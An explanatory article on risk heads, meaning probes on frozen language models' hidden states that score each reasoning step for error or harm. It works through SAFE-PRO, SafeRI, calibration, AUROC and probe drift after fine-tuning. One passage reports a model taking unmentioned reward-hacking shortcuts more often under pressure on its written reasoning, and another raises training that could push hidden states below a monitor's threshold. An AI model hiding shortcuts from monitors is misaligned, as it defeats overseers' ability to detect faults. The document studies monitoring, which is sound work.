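# Risk heads on frozen language models: estimating the safety of each reasoning step, and testing whether the estimate is sound

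## What is a risk head, and what does it predict?

A risk head is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state at the end of a reasoning step as input and returns a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the step is to be wrong or to lead to harm. Here, "base model" means the language model the head is attached to, which may be an instruction-tuned chat model. The base model is frozen, meaning that training changes only the head's weights.

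The score is useful because a system can act on it before the model finishes its answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use such a score to end a model's reasoning once an intermediate answer looks right. In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use one to help decide when the model should stop and ask the user a clarifying question. How far to trust such a decision depends on what the score estimates, and researchers use "risk" and "safety" for quantities that can conflict at the same step.

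### From text to a vector

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a typical model with eight billion weights), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most current models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. A small neural network, the MLP, then transforms each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared running total. Leaving out some rescaling, layer ℓ computes

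$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The value of $h_\ell$ at one position is the hidden state of that token at that layer.

A trace is the full reasoning that a model writes in one attempt, and a step is one segment of it, such as a sentence or a paragraph. A step's prefix is the prompt together with the trace up to the end of that step. In a model that writes from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last token of a step is the first position whose hidden state can depend on the whole step and everything before it. The model also predicts the start of the next step from this position, which gives some reason to expect the hidden state to contain information relevant to that prediction. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) make a similar argument in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows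 When It's Lying*. A model that has just written that the sun orbits the Earth is more likely to next call this a past misconception than a model that has written that the Earth orbits the sun, so its internal state should reflect the falsehood.

This shows only that the last token can summarise the step. Later tokens can attend directly to earlier ones, so the last token doesn't have to encode every fault in the step.

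The prefix and the model's weights fully determine the vector, so it adds no new information. The layers rearrange information so that a simple classifier can use it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion next to raw computer code for the same image. The code holds at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion in time to react only from the photograph. The natural comparison for any head is therefore a text baseline, a classifier that uses visible features of the text and no hidden states. If the baseline predicts as well as the head, reading the hidden states has not improved the prediction.

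### From the vector to a number

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some property from hidden states, and a risk head is a probe whose output is an estimate of risk. The simplest kind is logistic regression. For a hidden state $h$ with $d$ entries, the probe has a weight for each entry, collected in a vector $w$, and one further number $b$:

$$r = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

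The probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its weight, adds up the products and $b$, and applies the sigmoid function σ to turn the total into a score between 0 and 1. For a hidden state with only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), weights (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and $b$ = −0.2, the total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the score is σ(0.7), or about 0.67.

To find the weights, researchers collect many hidden states, each with a label $y$ of 1 for bad and 0 for good, and let an optimiser minimise the average of

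$$-\left[\,y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\,\right].$$

Under this formula, a bad step with a score of 0.67 has a loss of 0.40. The same step with a score of 0.05 would have a loss of 3.0, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

$w$ is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as the state moves along it. A linear probe can succeed only to the extent that such a direction exists. According to Barez and colleagues, the idea that models represent concepts as directions is a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others. Many heads, including those of Cai and colleagues, therefore put a small nonlinear layer between the hidden state and the output. The extra layer is not always necessary. Zhang and colleagues searched over both designs, and many of the probes they selected were linear.

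The prefix determines the hidden state, so changing the prompt changes the probe's input. Prompted probing therefore adds an instruction about the property of interest, such as to look out for mistakes, before reading the hidden state.

### Harmful content and faulty reasoning

In this literature, "safety" sometimes means freedom from harmful content and sometimes freedom from reasoning error. Cai and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. A user supplies a picture of a bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks the model to clean the bathroom by following instructions that call for both. Mixing them releases chlorine gas, but Cai and colleagues report that mainstream models frequently calculate the quantities as if the request were routine. The answer is dangerous even if the arithmetic is correct. An error in a child's homework sum, on the other hand, is a reasoning failure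 that endangers nobody.

Cai and colleagues address harmful content, as do *SafeSpec* (2026), which attaches a small safety head to a frozen model, and *ProbGuard* (2026), which estimates the chance of an unsafe response from the model's output probabilities. Zhang and colleagues address the correctness of answers in mathematics and logic. A good result on one of these problems is no evidence about the other, because the 0 and 1 labels mean different things in each.

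Content about a hazard can be safe. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a separate guard model to check the actions of AI agents, distinguishes the presence of a risk source from an unsafe judgment, because an agent may meet something dangerous, recognise it and handle it correctly. For example, a trace that warns the user never to mix bleach with acid is safe, but a head that had only learned to react to hazardous topics would flag it.

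### Local error, continuation risk and outcome label

Even if we settle on one meaning of safety, such as correct reasoning, "the risk of step 3" could mean any of the following.

- *Local error* is a fault in the step itself, judged on what precedes it. It is 1 if the step contains a fault and 0 if it does not.
- *Continuation risk* is the probability that reasoning continued from the step's prefix ends in a wrong or harmful answer.
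- The *outcome label* is a single label for the finished trace, 1 for a bad ending and 0 for a good one. Every step of the trace inherits the same value.

Continuation risk cannot be observed directly, but it can be estimated. *ProbGuard* samples several complete responses, called rollouts, from the same point, judges each one safe or unsafe, and uses the unsafe fraction as the estimate. With $N$ independent rollouts and a true risk $q$, the standard error is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/N}$, which is about 0.10 for a risk of 0.7 and 20 rollouts. The resulting label is therefore rough unless the number of rollouts is very large. Continuation risk also depends on the model as well as the text. A stronger model continuing from the same prefix might correct the mistake, which would lower the risk.

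An invented example shows how far the values can diverge. Pens come in packs of three, and each pack costs 2 euros. If someone buys twelve pens with a 20-euro note, how much change is due? The answer is 12 euros. Suppose the model writes the trace below, and 20 rollouts from the end of each unfinished prefix give the continuation risks in the fourth column.

| Step | What the model writes | Local error | Continuation risk | Outcome label |
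|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Twelve pens make four packs. | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | Four packs cost 6 euros. | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 3 | The change is 20 − 6 = 14 euros. | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 4 | Check: 4 × 2 is 8, not 6, so the change is 12 euros. | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

At step 2 the local error is 1, the continuation risk is 0.70 and the outcome label is 0. All three are correct, because the step is false, the model usually fails to recover from it, and this time it did recover. The subtraction in step 3 is correct given the earlier 6 euros, but the continuation risk is highest there because the model has now committed to a wrong total. A head that detected local errors perfectly would give step 3 a score of 0, which would be a large error when tested against rollouts.

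If the model had stopped after step 3, the outcome label would be 1 for every step, including the harmless first one. Cai and colleagues label every step of an unsafe branch as unsafe in the same way, and they acknowledge that the labels are noisy because early steps may be harmless.

Continuation risk is the average outcome label over all the ways the model might continue from the prefix, and the label of one finished trace is a single draw from that distribution. A head trained on outcome labels can therefore learn to approximate continuation risk, given enough suitable traces. Outcome labels provide no similar way to learn local error.

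Some published heads do not fit neatly into one category. The head in *SafeSpec* is meant to assess the current step in its context, which is closest to local error. Cai and colleagues describe their score as the probability that a step lies on a branch leading to an unsafe completion, but they train on outcome labels. Zhang and colleagues compare each intermediate answer with the true answer to the problem. This makes step 3 above incorrect because it arrives at 14 euros, even though its reasoning is sound and the trace ends well. Their label therefore falls between a local verdict and an outcome.

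The right quantity to predict depends on the task. Repairing a trace requires knowing which step contains the fault, while deciding whether to interrupt the model requires the continuation risk, and it hardly matters which step caused the problem. Outcome labels are popular mainly because they are easy to collect.

### How to grade a head: AUROC and calibration

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three bad steps score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four good steps score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad step at 0.9 outscores all four good steps, and the ones at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore three. Ten of the twelve possible pairs of a bad and a good step are therefore in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

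AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we divided all seven scores by ten, it would still be 0.83, but a step that had scored 0.9 would now score 0.09 and no longer look alarming. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a risk head is well calibrated, about 80 in 100 of the steps that score about 0.8 turn out bad. A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, we sort the scores into bins, take the gap between the average score and the observed frequency of bad steps in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. If 100 steps score 0.2 and 30 of them are bad, while another 100 score 0.8 and 60 are bad, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2 and the expected calibration error is 0.15.

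A well-calibrated head can still be useless. Suppose half the steps in a collection are certain to end badly and half are certain to end well. A head that always returned 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it could not tell the two kinds of step apart. Cai and colleagues use "calibrated" in a much more demanding sense. Their bound on unsafe completions assumes that the score is within a small distance ε of the true continuation risk at *every* step the model can reach, whereas the constant head is off by 0.5 at every step. An ordinary calibration figure cannot establish their assumption because it averages over many steps.

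### Where the idea came from

Around the mid-2010s, researchers began training simple classifiers on the internal activations of language-processing networks to see whether the classifiers could recover properties such as parts of speech or sentence length. Alain and Bengio popularised the name "probe" for a linear classifier of this kind and compared probes to thermometers, because they measure a network without affecting it. They studied image-recognition networks. In one, ResNet-50, the error of a probe trained to identify the object in a photograph fell from 99% at the raw input to 31% at the last block of layers. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, however, untrained random layers were enough to cut a probe's error from 8% to 2%, so a successful probe need not reveal anything the network has learned.

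Azaria and Mitchell used the method to detect whether a statement is true. They wrote 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, fed them to two language models of about seven billion weights each, trained a small network on the hidden states from five topics, and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Asking one of the models directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, reached at most 56% on any topic. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) applied the same idea to a broader class of errors, including failures of reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether a statement is true. If that is right, the hidden states for an error that the model recalls fluently could look much like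 those for a fact.

The 2023 figures are now of historical interest, because they cover only single factual sentences and small models that did not write long chains of reasoning. Newer studies probe reasoning traces instead, and the first one relevant here is by Zhang and colleagues. They also give a reason not to extrapolate from the older work. Their probe did much worse when they repeated the experiment on an ordinary chat model, the counterpart of one of their reasoning models.

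Process reward models developed alongside probes as another way to grade steps. A process reward model is a separate model, usually a language model, trained to read the text of a trace and grade each step. (An outcome reward model grades only the finished answer.) Zhang and colleagues place their probe alongside these learned verifiers, among which they include the 2023 work of Lightman and colleagues. A process reward model's grades are ambiguous in the same way as a risk head's, because the training labels may be verdicts on the step itself or frequencies from rollouts. Unlike a risk head, a process reward model takes the text as input and has to interpret it.

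### Why read hidden states at all?

The most obvious reason to use a risk head is that it adds little computation. The base model already computes its hidden states when it writes the trace, so a linear probe on a state of 4,096 numbers adds only about 4,096 multiplications per step. A model with eight billion weights needs billions for every token. Using a process reward model means running a second large model over the whole text. Rollouts take far more computation, since 20 rollouts of 500 tokens at each of 40 steps require generating 400,000 tokens to score one trace. However, a risk head requires access to the model's internals, which outside customers of a closed model generally lack.

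The other reason is that written reasoning can leave out what matters. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes a result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts, talk of "hacking" the task fell by 61%, while the share of such shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that relied on the text would have recorded an improvement. This is a good reason to look somewhere other than the text, but it would take a separate experiment to show whether a probe would have caught the unmentioned shortcuts.

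Zhang and colleagues offer more direct evidence that hidden states can contain information the model has not yet written. They applied a probe to the hidden state at the end of each paragraph leading to an intermediate answer, and found that it could predict whether the answer would be right before the model wrote it. Accuracy rose steeply over the first tenth of the paragraphs, little through the middle, and noticeably again over the last tenth, just before the answer appeared. Some of this information may also be present in the wording of those paragraphs, and measuring how much would require a comparison with a text baseline.

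## How is a risk head built and trained?

Cai and colleagues built their head for SAFE-PRO, their system for asking clarifying questions. Their paper makes a good worked example because it describes every stage, from the network and its labels to the rule that turns a score into an action. SAFE-PRO works with models that accept pictures as well as text, and they tested it on two, LLaVA-NeXT-LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It targets requests in which the picture and the text are each harmless alone but dangerous together, like the one about bleach and toilet cleaner.

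### The network

At the end of reasoning step $j$, the head takes the final-layer hidden state $h_j$ of the step's last token and computes

$$r_j = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 h_j + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

$W_1$ is a table of weights that reduces the hidden state from $d$ numbers to $d/16$. GELU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Without it, the two layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. $W_2$ then takes a weighted sum of the $d/16$ numbers, and σ turns that sum into the score.

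For LLaVA-NeXT, $d$ is 4,096, so the middle layer has 256 units. $W_1$ has 256 × 4,096 = 1,048,576 parameters, $b_1$ and $W_2$ have 256 each, and $b_2$ has one, for a total of 1,049,089. In general, a head has $d^2/16 + d/8 + 1$ parameters, which is about 0.80 million for Qwen2.5-VL, where $d$ is 3,584. Each head is roughly 0.01% of the size of its base model. A linear head for LLaVA-NeXT would need only 4,097 parameters.

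The head may not need its middle layer, but Cai and colleagues did not test a linear version. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), replacing a linear probe with a network with one middle layer of 16, 64 or 256 units lowered the average AUROC by 0.001 to 0.004 across 13 models, even with a million training labels. The 256-unit layer is as wide as the one in the SAFE-PRO head for LLaVA-NeXT. However, that experiment used labels for truth, and the right architecture for risk could differ.

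### The labels

The training data come from *When Safe Unimodal Inputs Collide* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project that introduced a training method called SRPO and a dataset called SSUI, which contains 4,779 pairs of a picture and a request. In SRPO, the model first writes a reference trace for a request. At each step of that trace, it samples new continuations from the same prefix until one passes a check on its final answer and another fails. SRPO uses these pairs of continuations to train the model to prefer the one that passed.

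SAFE-PRO reuses the pairs to train its head. Every step in a continuation gets the label 0 if the continuation passed and 1 if it failed, so nobody has to judge individual steps.

In the following invented example, the shared prefix ends with the model noting that the picture shows bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner.

| Step after the prefix | Safe continuation (all labels 0) | Unsafe continuation (all labels 1) |
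|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instructions call for both products. | The instructions call for both products. |
| 2 | Together they would release chlorine gas. | The floor measures 6 square metres. |
| 3 | The user should choose only one. | That takes 12 ml of one and 18 ml of the other. |

Step 1 is the same sentence after the same prefix in both continuations, so its hidden state is identical, but it gets a different label in each. The floor area in step 2 is harmless but gets the label 1. Cai and colleagues call this weak supervision and rely on the head to learn the pattern from many noisy labels.

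In these pairs, both labels occur for the same picture and request, so the head can't do well just by recognising a dangerous subject, as it could if the safe traces were about cooking and the unsafe ones about chemicals.

The words "safe" and "unsafe" describe this check only loosely. In SRPO, a continuation passes only if its final step contains the reference answer, and SAFE-PRO requires a response to be both safe and effective. A vague but harmless ending can therefore fail, and all its steps would then get the label 1.

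Training minimises cross-entropy, the same loss as for a linear probe, averaged over all the labelled steps. For step 1 in the example, the two copies contribute $-\log(1-r)$ and $-\log r$, and their sum is smallest at $r = 0.5$. This is a reasonable score for a step that could still lead to either ending. Because the base model is frozen at this stage, its hidden states can be computed once and stored for training the head. Training takes three passes over the stored states and a few hours on one A100, a data-centre GPU.

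### What an AUROC of 0.894 measures

With Qwen2.5-VL as the base model, the head separated safe from unsafe continuations on held-out SSUI branches with an AUROC of 0.894. Predictive entropy, which measures how unsure the model was of its own wording, reached 0.612.

The result is good evidence that the hidden state at the end of a step contains information about which kind of branch the step belongs to. The branches come in pairs, so the subject of the request can't explain much of the result.

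The test result measures how well the head predicts labels made by the same procedure as the training labels. Nobody verified the risk of each step, so the result doesn't show how well the head detects dangerous steps. A perfect detector would be marked wrong for giving "The floor measures 6 square metres" a low risk score. A head that only reacted to the tone of a warning would do well, because safe branches tend to contain warnings.

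Entropy is also a weak baseline because it isn't trained on the labels. A text baseline trained on the same branches would be a fairer comparison. The paper's ablation section (6.5) adds only an expected calibration error of 0.046, computed over 15 bins. It includes no text baseline and doesn't test whether a step's length or position would predict the label equally well. For instance, unsafe branches might run longer because they work through quantities, and late steps would then mostly have the label 1. The paper also doesn't specify whether the held-out branches come from requests absent from the training set.

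### From a score to a question

SAFE-PRO doesn't act on the risk score alone. It first computes how surprising the model's own words were to it, on average, over the $n$ tokens of a step:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_j = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i \mid \text{everything before } z_i).$$

It then rescales this number so that the 5th percentile on a separate set of examples becomes 0 and the 95th becomes 1, and cuts off anything outside that range. If those percentiles were 0.2 and 1.2, a step with an average of 0.3 would get an entropy score, PE, of 0.1. The signal that controls the system is the average of the two scores,

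$$u_j = 0.5\,\mathrm{PE}_j + 0.5\,r_j.$$

If $u$ is at least 0.65, the model stops and asks a clarifying question, such as whether the user intends to use both products or just one. The user's reply goes into the trace, and the model resumes reasoning. The model asks at most three questions, to limit interruptions. Values between 0.3 and 0.65 mark steps for extra training but have no effect in the finished system.

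Cai and colleagues combine the scores because entropy alone can mislead. It can be high when a model is only choosing between two harmless phrasings, and low when the model makes a dangerous assumption. The default settings correct only the first problem, as some made-up steps show.

| Step | Entropy | Risk | $u$ | Does the model ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant and harmless | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.475 | No |
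| Very hesitant, somewhat risky | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.675 | Yes |
| Hesitant and risky | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.700 | Yes |
| Confident and unsafe | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.525 | No |

In the last row, the head estimates a probability near 1 that the step belongs to an unsafe branch, but the total is only 0.05 + 0.475 = 0.525, so the model continues without asking a question. Even a risk score of 1 would trigger a question only if the entropy were at least 0.3. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that only the training stage addresses such steps. This is a serious weakness in the gate, because confident mistakes are one of their reasons for adding a risk score.

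### The safety bound

The paper also proves an upper limit on how often the gated system can produce an unsafe answer. Let $q(s)$ be the continuation risk at step $s$ if nobody intervenes, and call a step critical if $q(s)$ is at least some chosen level $\rho_0$. The bound is

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe}] \le m(\xi + \delta) + \Pr[B].$$

Here $m$ is an upper limit on the expected number of critical steps in an episode, and $\xi$ is the expected fraction of them that the gate might miss because their entropy is low. $\delta$ is the largest probability that a question fails to resolve the risk, and $B$ is the event that a critical step would have triggered a question but the model has already asked three.

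The proof assumes that every unsafe ending involves at least one critical step that the gate missed, that a question failed to resolve, or that came after the questions ran out. The probability of at least one such failure can't exceed the expected number of failures, which gives the right-hand side.

The proof also assumes that the head is calibrated in the demanding sense, so that $|r(s) - q(s)| \le \varepsilon$ at every reachable step. A critical step then has a risk score of at least $\rho_0 - \varepsilon$. If $\beta$ is the weight on the risk score and $\tau$ is the threshold, the gate can't miss a critical step as long as

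$$\tau \le \beta(\rho_0 - \varepsilon).$$

Under the default settings, the left side is 0.65 and the right side is below 0.5, so the condition fails for any $\rho_0$ and $\varepsilon$, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if $\rho_0 - \varepsilon$ is 0.8, every critical step with an entropy below 0.5 must be counted as a possible miss in the bound.

This can make the bound useless. For example, if there are at most two critical steps on average, the gate might miss 40% of them ($\xi = 0.4$), questions fail 10% of the time, and $\Pr[B]$ is 0.02, then the bound is 2 × (0.4 + 0.1) + 0.02 = 1.02, but a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. If $\xi$ were zero, the bound would be 0.22. When $\rho_0 - \varepsilon$ is 0.8, lowering the threshold to 0.4 would make $\xi$ zero, but then any step with an entropy of 0.8 or more would trigger a question even at zero risk.

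The calibration assumption is doubtful for a reason that lies in the labels. SRPO samples until it has one continuation of each kind, so half of the pair is unsafe however rarely the model goes wrong from that prefix. Let $\pi$ be the true continuation risk at the prefix. By Bayes' rule, a head that fits labels from such pairs perfectly would learn the distorted odds

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi},$$

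if both continuations contribute equally many steps. Suppose the model goes wrong 10% of the time from the prefix and 25% of the time after one particular next step. The true odds after that step are 1 to 3, the correction factor is 9, and the head returns odds of 3 to 1, or a score of 0.75. The calibration error of 0.046 can't rule this out if the held-out branches come in the same artificial balance.

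### What the ablations add

The experiments help show whether the risk score is useful in practice. Cai and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on 391 requests from SSUI-Dialog, a dataset they made by deleting the detail that determines whether a request is safe. A second model played a user who confirmed the dangerous intention when asked. The attack success rate is the percentage of these dialogues that ended in an unsafe answer. The number of questions was counted in dialogues that reached a safe and complete answer.

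| Version | Attack success (%) | Average questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full signal | 15.83 | 0.62 |
| Risk score only | 21.45 | 0.48 |
| Entropy only | 30.82 | 2.05 |
| Full signal, training steps chosen uniformly | 19.83 | 0.71 |
| Questions, but no extra training on risky steps | 24.71 | 1.15 |
| Extra training, but no questions | 38.50 | 0 |

Using the full signal instead of entropy alone roughly halves the attack success rate and takes less than a third as many questions. With 391 dialogues, a rate near 20% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so a 15-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5.6-point gap between the full signal and the risk score alone could more easily be due to chance.

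The risk-only version could satisfy the theorem's condition. Its weight $\beta$ is 1, so if the threshold stayed at 0.65, any $\rho_0 - \varepsilon$ of at least 0.65 would be enough. But it did worse than the default. An upper limit doesn't have to rank systems correctly, so the theorem could still be right, but it is a poor guide to choosing the weights.

SAFE-PRO also uses the score to choose which steps get extra practice during training, which complicates these comparisons. It picks each step with a probability proportional to $r^{1.5}$, so it picks a step that scores 0.8 eight times as often as one that scores 0.2. Cai and colleagues prove that such sampling can make training less noisy if high scores tend to coincide with large updates. In their ablation, choosing steps uniformly raised attack success by four points, which supports the sampling rule, but they did not measure noise.

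These results support using a risk signal alongside entropy. They don't show that the signal has to come from hidden states, because no version replaced the head with a risk score computed from the text.

### Refitting the head when the base model changes

SAFE-PRO freezes the base model only while the head trains. Cai and colleagues then fine-tune the model on dialogues to teach it to ask questions. This changes the hidden states, so they refit the head for one pass through the data. In the last stage, they keep the head fixed and train the base model again with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and makes the better ones more likely.

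The finished system therefore combines a later version of the model with a head fitted to an earlier one. A penalty keeps the two versions close, but Cai and colleagues don't report the head's AUROC after the last stage. The reward also includes a small bonus for asking fewer questions, so training might push the model toward hidden states that happen to keep the head's score below the threshold.

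Studies of simpler probes suggest that the mismatch can matter a lot. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for properties such as harmfulness and private information on two chat models, then retested the probes after updating the models. Many of the updates used LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small set of added weights. After LoRA-type updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the variety. When an update only stored the weights at lower precision, AUROC fell that much in at most about 3% of cases.

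The information usually survived the update, since probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance in a subset of 42 cases. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels, which is to keep the old probe and fit a map from the new hidden states back to the old ones. The most worrying result for risk heads, which read the model's own writing, comes from a smaller comparison of 12 cases. Probes reading the model's responses lost 0.082 of AUROC there, compared with 0.030 for probes reading the prompt.

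*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with three billion weights. Fine-tuning the model to refuse harmful requests lowered the AUROC of standard probes by roughly 8 to 10 points on a 100-point scale.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) is the closest parallel to SAFE-PRO's last stage. It follows a model through GRPO training on coding problems, using a probe to identify which item the prompt had paired with a given name. The original probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and refitting the probe at each checkpoint recovered only about half of the loss, for a final accuracy of 0.792. The task has little to do with risk, but the result shows that refitting before GRPO, as SAFE-PRO does, may not be enough.

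Other updates do far less damage. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four pretrained models and applied them, without refitting, to chat and reasoning models derived from those models. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, yet AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A linear probe responds only to movement along its weight vector $w$, so a rotation can leave its ranking of requests largely intact.

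A gate needs more than good ranking, though. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the original models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. Such a shift barely changes AUROC, but SAFE-PRO compares its signal with a fixed threshold of 0.65, so the same kind of shift would change how often it interrupts the user.

The position a probe reads from may explain part of the disagreement. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes for a text's authorship worked almost as well after the model was trained further, if they read from positions inside the text. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the same information became harder to read in four of six model families, even for probes trained on the updated model. The end of a reasoning step is both part of a text and the place where the next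 step begins to form, so it is unclear which result applies to a risk head. It is safest to retest the head and its threshold after every change to the base model, and to refit the head if necessary.

### A linear head on a frozen model

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler head and keeps the base model's original weights frozen throughout. Like SAFE-PRO, it reads the final layer of models that accept pictures and text, but it scores every token instead of scoring once per step. The head is linear, with one output for "safe" and one for "unsafe". For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has 2 × 4,096 + 2 = 8,194 parameters, about 1/128 as many as the SAFE-PRO head. Converting the two outputs into a probability is equivalent to logistic regression on their difference.

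The labels are also much more specific. For each unsafe response, an automated procedure finds the point where it first becomes clearly risky. The hidden state just before that point gets the positive label, while states from the prompt and the early part of the response get the negative one. Training excludes the remaining positions. This avoids labeling the harmless beginning of a response as risky because of how it ends, but a person or program must locate the point where it becomes risky, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe content can emerge gradually.

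When the score exceeds 0.8, SafeRI switches on a LoRA adapter that steers the next eight tokens towards a safe continuation, and each further high score restarts the count. On a model with nine billion weights, this raised average safety from 86.56 to 88.88, while general ability barely changed, from 67.85 to 67.64. Keeping the adapter on all the time raised safety slightly more, to 89.41, but lowered general ability to 60.44. The head therefore helps mainly by letting the model behave normally when nothing is wrong.

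To test the head itself, Ma and colleagues paired safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. At the 0.8 threshold, 88.5% of the answers the head flagged were unsafe, and it caught 92.0% of the unsafe answers. Its F1, the harmonic mean of those two figures, is 0.902, which can't be compared with SAFE-PRO's AUROC of 0.894 because the measures and test sets differ. The safe answers refuse or redirect the request and the unsafe ones show willingness to help, so a baseline that uses only the text might also separate them, but the paper doesn't include one.

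Even SafeRI doesn't entirely avoid the problem of a changing model. Its head learns from hidden states produced with the adapter off. When the adapter is on, it changes the middle layers, which changes the final-layer states that the head reads. The head's scores on those changed states determine how long the adapter stays on.

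## Which hidden states and which labels should the head learn from?

SAFE-PRO, SafeRI and the risk head in *SCPRM* (2026) all read the model's final layer, one token at a time. *SCPRM* scores steps of reasoning over a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Reading the final layer is simple, but a 30-token step in a 32-layer model produces 960 hidden states, and the head could use any of them or an average of several.

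### The last token or an average

In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared several of these inputs. They trained probes on traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to detect steps that introduce incorrect or unsupported information. They treated each sentence as a step, so traces averaged 18 to 32 steps, depending on the model.

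One common input is the average over all tokens written so far. If step $i$ has $L_i$ tokens, step $t$ makes up a share

$$\frac{L_t}{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_t}$$

of that average. When all steps are equally long, the share is $1/t$, so the twentieth step accounts for only 5% of the probe's input. An error there has little effect on the average, and the effect keeps shrinking as the trace grows.

Averaging only over the current step avoids this problem, but Lu and colleagues argue that it still gives too little weight to the end of the step. They write the hidden state of the step's $j$-th token as a starting state $h_0$ plus the changes $u_1, \dots, u_j$ that each token has brought. The average over the step's $L$ tokens is then

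$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} h_j = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(1 - \frac{k-1}{L}\right)u_k.$$

In a ten-token step, the change at the first token has a weight of 1 and the change at the tenth has a weight of 0.1. A sentence like "Four packs cost 6 euros" only becomes false near its end, where changes get little weight.

The formula is always true, because each $u_k$ is the difference between two neighbouring states. But these differences may not represent information building up from token to token, because a transformer builds its running total across the layers at one position, and the state at the next position starts from a different token. The formula also gives every change a weight of 1 in the last token's state, so the argument alone would favour using the last token.

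Lu and colleagues instead average over the current step with weights proportional to $\exp\big((j-1)/(L-1)\big)$, so the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. In a ten-token step, the first token gets 5.8% of the weight and the last gets 15.7%, compared with 10% each in a plain average. They then rescale the averaged vector to length 1.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

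| Input to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Weighted average within the step | 0.878 |
| Average within the step, favouring tokens the model found improbable | 0.866 |
| Largest value of each entry within the step | 0.862 |
| Last token of the step | 0.855 |
| Least probable token of the step | 0.837 |
| Average over all tokens so far | 0.823 |
| Statistics of token probabilities, without hidden states | 0.747 |

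Replacing the average over all tokens with the weighted average raised AUROC by 0.056 on Llama, 0.058 on Qwen and 0.029 on the reasoning model. This is good evidence against averaging over the whole trace when the goal is to judge the current step. The evidence against using only the last token is weaker, because doing so achieves more than half of the gain on Llama, and the remaining gap of 0.023 is not much larger than the reported spread of ±0.016.

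Dilution can't be the only reason late errors are hard to detect. For every input that Lu and colleagues compared by position on Llama, AUROC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the trace to about 0.82 in the last third. This includes their own input, which excludes the tokens of earlier steps. They suggest that new errors become harder to distinguish as context accumulates in the hidden states.

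With a fixed alarm threshold of 0.5, the pattern was reversed, and the probes caught only 31% to 34% of the errors in the first third but over 80% in the last. Errors are rarer early on, so the probes gave lower scores there, and most early errors stayed below the threshold even though the ranking was best there.

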